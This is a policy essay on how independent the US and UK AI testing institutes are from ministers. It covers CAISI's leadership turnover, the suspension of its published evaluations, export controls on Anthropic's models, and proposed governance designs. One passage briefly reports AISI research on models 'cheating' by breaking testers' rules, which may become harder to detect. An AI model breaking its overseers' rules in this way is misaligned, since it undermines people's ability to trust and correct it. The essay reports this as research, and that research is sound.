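The Commerce Department created the American institute at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and works with industry on voluntary standards. NIST suited an institute without powers, because such an institute's influence depends on companies trusting its measurements. According to NIST, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models, and the institute published results from pre-release tests that it ran with its British counterpart.

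In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Congress did not have to approve the change, because no statute had created the institute or defined its work. The center's responsibilities still have no basis in law, though a House bill would give them one.

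The centre's present tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. That makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests. Its tests may still be sound, but a foreign government has more reason to doubt a favourable result from the centre than from a body that only tests.

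### Three heads in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he held the post for only about four days. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic.

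The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a different account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, so Burns never fully took up the post.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and on who made the decision. But the department did not say why it changed its mind, so its account does not rule out the Post's explanation, and neither account includes any complaint about his competence or conduct. It is reasonable to object to a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models and its rivals', but officials worried about that would presumably have raised it before choosing him, since his career was no secret. They could also have asked him to stay out of tests of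 Anthropic's models.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall "the next Director" and credited him with the leadership needed to make America first in the world at evaluating advanced models.

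Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) notes that the department gave no reason for the resignation. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had ousted both directors, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. The evidence that Fall was forced out is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting head since July. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. Because Raman already runs NIST, CAISI's parent agency, he may have less reason than most acting heads to please ministers. But this leaves CAISI without anyone whose only job is to lead and defend it.

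Neither Burns nor Fall had legal protection from dismissal, so *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided between their departures, did not change the legal position of CAISI's director.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), it also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI, a civilian body, had been publishing some of its own assessments.

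National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, so the instruction probably dates from the first week of June. AP writes that Congress began asking about the halt in August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked on 26 June for CAISI to be allowed to publish. In May, on White House officials' instructions, CAISI had also removed an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

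Despite the halt, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models in the comparison.

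Six days later, CAISI published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The testers had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it.

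A hospital could use results like these to decide how urgently to improve its defences, and critics of the government can check its decisions against them. But both reports were mainly about Chinese models, and publishing those models' weaknesses does not embarrass American companies. That may be why the government allowed the reports, though it has not explained the exceptions. CAISI's British partner could in any case have published its own findings on Kimi K3.

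CAISI has since published guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, according to NIST. AP's report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is therefore slightly too broad. But NIST's incomplete lists showed no newer assessment of a named model in late November or early December. Khanna complained that CAISI had also dropped its published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials.

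Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role and asked only that CAISI publish as much as possible. A narrower rule could have withheld dangerous details and still released the scores. The Kimi K3 report, for example, gave results without describing a usable attack.

The US government also gave CAISI the order privately, unlike the UK Education Secretary's public direction to Ofqual in 2020. Americans learned of it from unnamed officials who spoke to a newspaper.

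### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In mid-June the government acted against Anthropic, where Burns had worked. On a Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The next night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

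Officials said that Anthropic had known about the risk, released the models anyway and failed to honour the new executive order. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The restrictions were temporary.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick, who is responsible for CAISI, signed the letter that imposed the controls. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision. The people who most influenced it were Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards.

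The federal government can therefore take a leading model off the market within about a day, but its own testing centre, CAISI, has no formal part in the decision. Testing with CAISI is formally voluntary, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may feel that it has to cooperate.

CAISI had stopped publishing assessments, so outsiders had no official results to help them judge whether Mythos and Fable were unusually easy to misuse. Some of Axios's sources blamed the dispute largely on poor communication and a clash of personalities. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

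### Reporting to the White House

In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". By mid-October the centre had its third name, CAISSI, and Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

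On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Reuters' account of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

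In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. This may be the same arrangement. The centre still formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, so the people who answer to Congress for its work may not be directing it.

Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. CAISI's small part in the Anthropic dispute supports this argument, because even independent tests do little good if nobody consults them. Kratsios also has some influence over funding, and he told Congress in July that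 the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

But closeness to the president did not quickly bring the centre more money. It was still receiving $10 million a year in November, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly brought in the White House officials. That is too soon to judge the effect on funding, since Congress sets budgets annually.

Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry or the president, though no one has shown that anybody altered a test result. The halt to publication is a more definite concern, because outsiders cannot check whether a secret result reached the president unchanged. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the administration was presenting model safety as a security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

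OpenAI lobbied to strengthen CAISI and preserve its role, partly because it valued the centre's technical skill. But AI companies also have reason to fear that security agencies would judge their models more harshly than CAISI would and delay their release. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the centre was independent of the industry.

### The British institute

AISI grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any model safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce early access to their models, and the government hoped they would do the same for the institute. In the paper, the department promised to share findings with the public "appropriately",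 which left ministers and officials free to decide what to withhold.

AISI is part of the ministry, much as CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Its separate name and outside chair may make it look more independent than it is. A British minister could give AISI the same order that Cairncross gave CAISI, and AISI would have no statutory basis for refusing.

It did start with more money, and in 2023 the government said it would keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. Ministers didn't put this promise into law, but both parties have largely kept it. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said its funding was £66 million a year, and in October the Labour government added £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

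AISI recruits its specialists directly and compares itself to a startup within government. It has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. As Kratsios told Congress, governments struggle to recruit people who can test advanced models because those people could earn far more in the private sector.

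So many staff coming from the companies would be a warning sign under the measures Gilardi and Maggetti use for regulators' independence from industry. AISI's founding paper even welcomed offers from companies to lend it employees. Without such people, though, AISI would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how their models behave.

The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, has led it since it was a taskforce. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The government appointed Beaumont in September 2025, and he was still interim nine months later. AISI shares one of CAISI's weaknesses, because its head does not have a secure post, but its leadership has changed far less often, and there have been no comparable reports of ministers forcing anyone out.

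AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. AISI is therefore at least as close to the head of government as CAISI would be under the White House's plan. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than its American counterpart, which somewhat supports the argument that closeness helps. But British ministers do not appear to have required AISI to stop publishing before they would hear its advice.

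### A new name and a missing statute

British ministers have also changed their institute's aims without legislation. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding paper had listed bias and discrimination among the harms to study.

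Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was largely true, since its research in 2026 still covered loss of control over AI systems and AI's influence on people's opinions. But he was able to remove a subject from its remit just by announcing the change in Munich. He did this openly, as Lutnick did in the United States four months later, so critics could at least object.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for ways AI could help the economy. AISI's parent ministry therefore wanted the cooperation of a company whose models AISI tests. That gives a minister a reason to dislike an unflattering report on those models, although nobody has shown that the agreement affected AISI's work.

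In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would make the institute an arm's-length body, with some legal distance from ministers. No such law existed two years later. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it came to seem necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

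### What AISI publishes and who can stop it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept publishing findings about named models. In July 2026 it released results on the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its findings also appear in the reports that American companies issue with their new models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI. However, a company can decide which findings to include in its own report.

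Some of the institute's research is awkward for the whole industry, and a government that wanted only good news about AI would probably not have welcomed it. AISI has studied "cheating", when a model does something outside its task or breaks a rule its testers have set. More capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

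In a letter published in September 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The disclosure was awkward for AISI and for ministers, who had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

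On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents this as the end of an American block on foreign testers. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He also acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology cannot assume it will always have access.

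AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and the company may have to refuse if the US government asks it to. This gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with both, which might make it cautious about what it publishes. Protection from British ministers would not solve this problem. AISI's letter about Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence that it has not been too cautious.

### Institutes elsewhere

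The EU's AI Office has much more legal power. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office is not independent of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, operates within a public agency for information technology and has no power to penalise companies. It mostly publishes guidance, such as advice on preparing for AI incidents, which assumes that some are inevitable. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a basis in law that the British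 and American bodies lack, though not necessarily independence from ministers. Canada's institute also opened in November 2024, within the federal industry ministry, with C$50 million over five years.

### Why the two institutes have fared differently

AISI seems to have had more actual independence than CAISI since 2025. Legal protection cannot explain the difference, because neither body has any. The number of veto players, which helped to protect the heads of regulators in Hanretty and Koop's study of Western Europe, does not explain it either. A British government with a majority in Parliament faces fewer veto players than an American president does, so by that measure AISI should have been less independent than CAISI.

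A better explanation may be what each government stands to gain from its institute. Britain has no major AI developer, and AISI's reputation gives ministers a say in how other countries and American companies handle AI risks. They would lose much of that influence if people suspected them of doctoring the results. In the United States, a bad test result could delay a leading company's main product, so officials have a strong reason to control the tests, whether they want to speed up releases or restrict them.

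Party politics probably matters too. A Conservative government created AISI, and the Labour government that followed kept it and gave it more money. CAISI began under a Democratic president, and Lutnick presented its first renaming as a break with that president's policies. The director whom the White House reportedly removed had worked for a company it was quarrelling with. By the ally principle, AISI may be free because its governments have so far agreed with it.

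CAISI published results from tests of unreleased models under Biden, but officials under Trump told it to stop publishing assessments. It had no statute under either president, and its yearly grant from Congress stayed at $10 million, so the change came from something other than the law or the budget.

The move towards secrecy may have come partly because the models had become much better at hacking by 2026, and some American officials who favoured it may have had no political motive. But AISI tested many of the same models in the same months and kept publishing. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States has more secrets to protect in this field and its security agencies wanted the work for themselves.

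AISI's larger budget and staff may also have protected it, because a body that regularly finds weaknesses that companies and other agencies have missed is harder to ignore. But the money came from politicians who already wanted the institute to succeed, so the budget could be a result of their support as much as a cause of AISI's freedom.

A comparison of only two institutes that differ in so many ways can't show how much each of these explanations contributes. AISI may also be less independent than it looks. British ministers could be steering it by telephone, or its staff could be avoiding subjects that would annoy ministers, and neither would leave much trace. AISI's independence would face a harder test if ministers were trying to attract investment from a company, AISI found a serious flaw in that company's model, and ministers asked it not to publish.

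## Whether the division of powers suits an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute's jobs can include testing models and publishing the results, advising ministers in confidence, setting standards for other testers, and delaying or blocking a model's release. The harm from political interference varies between these jobs, as does the harm from a mistake that no elected politician can correct. No single rule for appointing and removing the head therefore suits them all.

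### Rules for each job

| Job | Harm from political interference | Harm from an unaccountable mistake | Rules that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and publishing | High | Moderate | Minister appoints for one fixed term; removal for cause |
| Confidential advice | Low | Low | Minister appoints; removal at will |
| Setting test standards | Moderate | Moderate | Board with staggered terms; several institutions appoint; removal for cause |
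| Delaying or blocking a model | Very high | Very high | Minister appoints; removal for cause; minister can overrule in public |

A government has most to gain from giving up control over testing. As an invented example, suppose one new model in five has a serious flaw, and the institute's tests find 80% of such flaws and raise no false alarms. If the institute publishes every flaw it finds, a model without an adverse report has about a 5% chance of being flawed. If ministers suppress half of the adverse reports, the chance rises to 13%, and if they suppress all of them, it rises to 20%, the same as with no testing.

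A hospital choosing a model cannot see how many reports ministers have suppressed, so it will trust a model's clean record less even when they have suppressed none. Ministers face the same commitment problem with an electricity regulator, and allowing them to remove the institute's head only for cause helps for the same reason.

A mistaken test result usually does less lasting damage. A company can publish its own evidence, other countries' institutes can repeat the test, and anyone can do so if the model is open-weight. Missing a flaw is more serious because others may not look again, but a minister is badly placed to notice the mistake. The grounds for removal should probably include repeated technical failure confirmed by outside scientists, but not disagreement over a result.

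Confidential advice is different because the minister decides what to do with it and answers to voters for the decision. A minister won't listen to an adviser they distrust, however well the law protects the adviser's job, so it is reasonable to let ministers remove advisers at will. This becomes risky if the adviser also runs the tests, because they might tone down a published result to keep the minister's favour. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. That may well make the institute more useful to the government, but someone else should have the final say over what it publishes.

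A government or company that can choose the test can get a model passed without altering the result. Interference with standards is easier to notice than a changed result, though, because a published standard applies to every company. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns that there is no settled science of testing advanced models. A board is more likely than a single head to notice a bad standard. A minister could send a standard back and publish the reasons, but should not be able to rewrite it. Some tests have to stay secret, or companies will train their models to pass them. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so it matters more who chose the people who wrote it.

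Both kinds of harm are greatest when someone can block a model. A decision to allow a release may be impossible to reverse if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, and a mistaken block could keep a useful tool from millions of people. Politicians have strong reasons to interfere, to protect the country's leading company or to punish one they are quarrelling with. But voters should also be able to hold someone responsible for such a large decision.

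Germany's merger rules suggest a compromise. A safety authority would decide only whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a minister could overrule it for wider reasons, publicly and in writing. The authority's head would need protection from removal at will, or the minister could avoid the open procedure by threatening dismissal. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* almost certainly rules out that protection for a body that can block products, so only the open procedure would remain. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises against any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and a power to block models seems a fair example if the president can dismiss whoever holds it at will.

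### How AI testing differs from ordinary regulation

Very few companies build the most advanced models. Only six signed the voluntary safety accord that the White House announced in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). With so few companies, a general instruction about models that can write malicious code may affect only one of them when it is issued, so a ban on instructions about individual cases gives little protection.

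The companies' leaders can also lobby the top of government directly. AI Central's *Free to Build* says that in May 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft order after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The draft reportedly included a 90-day review of new models. Letting ministers remove the institute's head at will guards against capture only if ministers are harder to influence than the head, and in this industry they may be easier to influence. That weakens the case for government control of the leadership.

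The institutes recruit many of their specialists from the companies they test. Suppose an institute's head could earn £300,000 a year more at one of those companies. Dismissal would then cost them no money, and they would fear it only as far as they cared about the work. But if a critical report cut their chance of a later job at the company from 50% to 20%, and three years in that job would bring an extra £900,000, the report would cost them £270,000 in expected earnings. (These figures are also invented.)

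Protection from dismissal does not reduce that pressure. FedScoop reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". These would bring in skills but might send many people back to companies they had tested. This strengthens the case for letting ministers remove a head with a conflict of interest, but the law can allow that without removal at will by listing undisclosed dealings with a company as a ground for dismissal. It can also bar a departing head from working for those companies for a couple of years, while continuing to pay them.

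Access to models is mostly voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant it at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. A head who is close to ministers may find it easier to get access, because companies have more reason to please the government than to please a laboratory. In the United States, the government has already renegotiated earlier agreements with companies to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

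But companies may share more with a technical body that they trust to keep politics out of its work. Voluntary access is therefore only a slight reason for government control, and a legal right of access would remove that reason. Until such a right exists, Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of company funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

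Test results can also be dangerous. Unlike an inspection of a stockbroker, a test of an advanced model may produce a national security secret, such as a working method of attack. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. This is a good reason for the government to control what the institute discloses and who sees its secrets, but a much weaker one for controlling its leadership, because security officials can remove sensitive material from a report without having the power to dismiss the institute's head. Nguyen and colleagues want rules on secrecy set before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

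The speed of AI development makes both problems worse. Models become outdated within months, so the government needs a quick way to replace an incompetent head rather than waiting for a seven-year term to end. But a minister can also do a lot of damage quickly. If a company shares a model 30 days before release, a minister who delays the institute's report by a month keeps it from customers when they most need it. The courts would reinstate few dismissed heads in time to matter. Rebecca Slaughter waited fifteen months for the Supreme Court's ruling, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time. A rule that allows removal only for cause would therefore work mainly by deterring ministers from improper dismissals.

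Rivalry between states gives each government a reason to go easy on its own companies and publicise the faults of foreign ones. Other countries know this, so they will discount the results of an institute that its government controls. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and those governments would probably be just as wary of one that the White House directed. Rivalry therefore weakens the case for government control of testing, but it strengthens the case for government control over whether to hold back a domestic company while a rival state's companies continue. Elected politicians should answer for that decision because it is a question of national strategy.

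### Proposals for reform

Most of the proposals say much more about what an institute should do than about who could dismiss its head.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended that the bill British ministers were then planning, which would put the AI Safety Institute at arm's length from government, create a technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The body would develop tests and standards and help outside assessors, but it would have no power over companies, because they might stop cooperating with a body that could punish them.

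The paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because this government body was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result. The paper's preferred model is the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance, is legally independent of the health ministry and leaves enforcement to another regulator. The design suits testing and publishing well, but "limited political control" will remain vague until the law specifies when a minister may dismiss the head.

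The campaign group ControlAI instead wants an institute with strong powers. Both the American and British versions of its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require licences to train a model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to run very large data centres and to build applications on licensed models. They would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence across general tasks.

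In the American version, commissioners with staggered terms would lead the regulator, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty. In the British version, ControlAI calls the regulator independent but places it under the science ministry. Each version also includes an AI Security Board that could order a company to shut down a model, but neither specifies who would appoint its members. This is a serious omission because the board would hold the most drastic power in the plan.

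Several bills in Congress would keep the work inside a government department. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee advanced H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would double the centre's funding to $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million and proposed that sum in an amendment, which he withdrew. FedScoop's account describes no rule on appointing or dismissing the director. A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre or rewriting its tasks by announcement, but it would not prevent another sudden departure like Collin Burns's unless it also protected the director.

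A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing of AI models in the Energy Department. Companies would have to take part before releasing any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. This is a useful limit on ministers, because a secretary who could raise the threshold alone could exempt a favoured company.

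OpenAI's proposals of June 2026 would strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main evaluator of advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the items on OpenAI's list have to happen in sequence, and that the most important requirements depend on steps OpenAI does not mention. Secure leadership at CAISI could reasonably be one of those steps.

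The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private assessors instead. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes the bill in detail. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the assessors. Companies with revenue above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire one to judge whether their safety plans were good enough. In an emergency, the government could restrict a model, subject to review.

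A company that hires its own assessor can look for a lenient one, and the main safeguard is the government's power to revoke a licence. A political appointee would hold that power, which works much like dismissal. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no bill in the wider package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to have a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

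In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Hassabis expects AI companies to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and computing power. Companies would at first share models with it voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set standards, run tests and decide which models could be released, and these three jobs call for different rules.

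Kahn (2026) says in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea gained support quickly. Nguyen and colleagues think that the form could work but that its funding invites a conflict of interest. They compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but critics fear that some public governors may come to share the industry's interests. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay only for shared testing equipment. Money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards, and established organisations such as the research institute RAND would run the tests.

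David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects from the other side. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the label "self-regulatory" a fig leaf for "a new regulatory agency that reports to the government" and predicted long queues for approval. He has a point about who would be in charge. If the body answered to the SEC, and the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, the White House could pressure it without formal power over its leaders.

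A private endowment would free an institute from both annual grants and company fees. If an institute spent 4% of its fund each year, it would need £1.65 billion to match AISI's £66 million budget. Trustees would choose the head and their own successors, so no minister or company could dismiss anyone, but neither could voters. A donor rich enough to pay for it might well own shares in AI companies. The institute would also have no right to test unreleased models or see classified evidence. It could still check other testers' methods and test models that anyone can download, so it would be a useful supplement to a public institute but a poor choice for blocking releases.

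Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would give the government the most direct control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and the government could block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

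Most criticisms of Amodei's plan are about who would hold these powers. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is insufficient and wants a ban on AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Le Pogam's objection is strong in the United States, where the government took two of Anthropic's own models offline in June 2026 after a few telephone calls and meetings. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal might restrain such decisions,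 but a blocking power without those safeguards would make them easier.

| Proposal | Who would appoint | Who could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | Not stated in its chapter on the institute | Not stated in its chapter on the institute |
| ControlAI, United States | President, with the Senate's consent; not stated for the AI Security Board | Not stated; the president at will since *Slaughter* |
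| ControlAI, Britain | Not stated | Not stated |
| H.R. 9363 | No rule reported; the Commerce Department chooses now | No rule reported; the government can dismiss at will now |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No rule reported; presumably the Energy Secretary | No rule reported; presumably the Energy Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Presumably the president for the under secretary; assessors choose their own leaders | Presumably the president for the under secretary; the government can revoke an assessor's licence |
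| Hassabis | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not stated; existing organisations choose their own leaders | Not stated |
| Privately endowed institute | Trustees | Trustees |
| Amodei | No rule reported | No rule reported; the president at will if a federal agency does the blocking |

### One failed test under four designs

Suppose a country's largest AI company plans to release a model in ten days. The government's testers find that people with no training can get it to plan attacks on hospital networks, and that its safeguards rarely stop them. The company disputes the findings and warns that a delay would let a foreign rival overtake it. The company is also about to announce a large data centre in a closely fought constituency. The testers can publish their findings but cannot block the release.

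| Design | Who can stop publication | Who can favour the company | Who gets the blame if attacks follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | The minister | The minister | The minister, if the failed test becomes known |
| Autonomous agency, removal at will | The head, perhaps under threat from the minister | The head or the minister | Mostly the head |
| Autonomous agency, removal for cause | The head, or security officials who classify the report | Mainly the head | The company, and the head if the report was late |
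| Industry-funded body | The board | The board, or the agency that oversees it | The industry, and then the government that trusted it |

In a ministry unit, the minister can delay a report on a model by asking for further checks until the model's release date has passed. This is legal, and the unit's staff may not see it as suppression. If the model does no harm, the public will probably never hear of the test. If the model is used to attack hospitals and a civil servant leaks the report, the minister has no excuse, because everyone knows the unit takes orders. The main advantage of this design is that it makes clear who is responsible, but that depends on someone leaking the report.

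If the agency is autonomous but the government can remove its head at will, the minister cannot order the agency to delay publishing a result, but can tell the head privately that the government would be disappointed to see it published. A head who wants to keep the job may then decide that the result needs more work, and the decision will appear to be the head's own. Voters will mostly blame the agency, since the law says it decides what to publish. This may be worse for the public than a ministry unit, because the minister bears much less responsibility for the delay while having almost as much influence.

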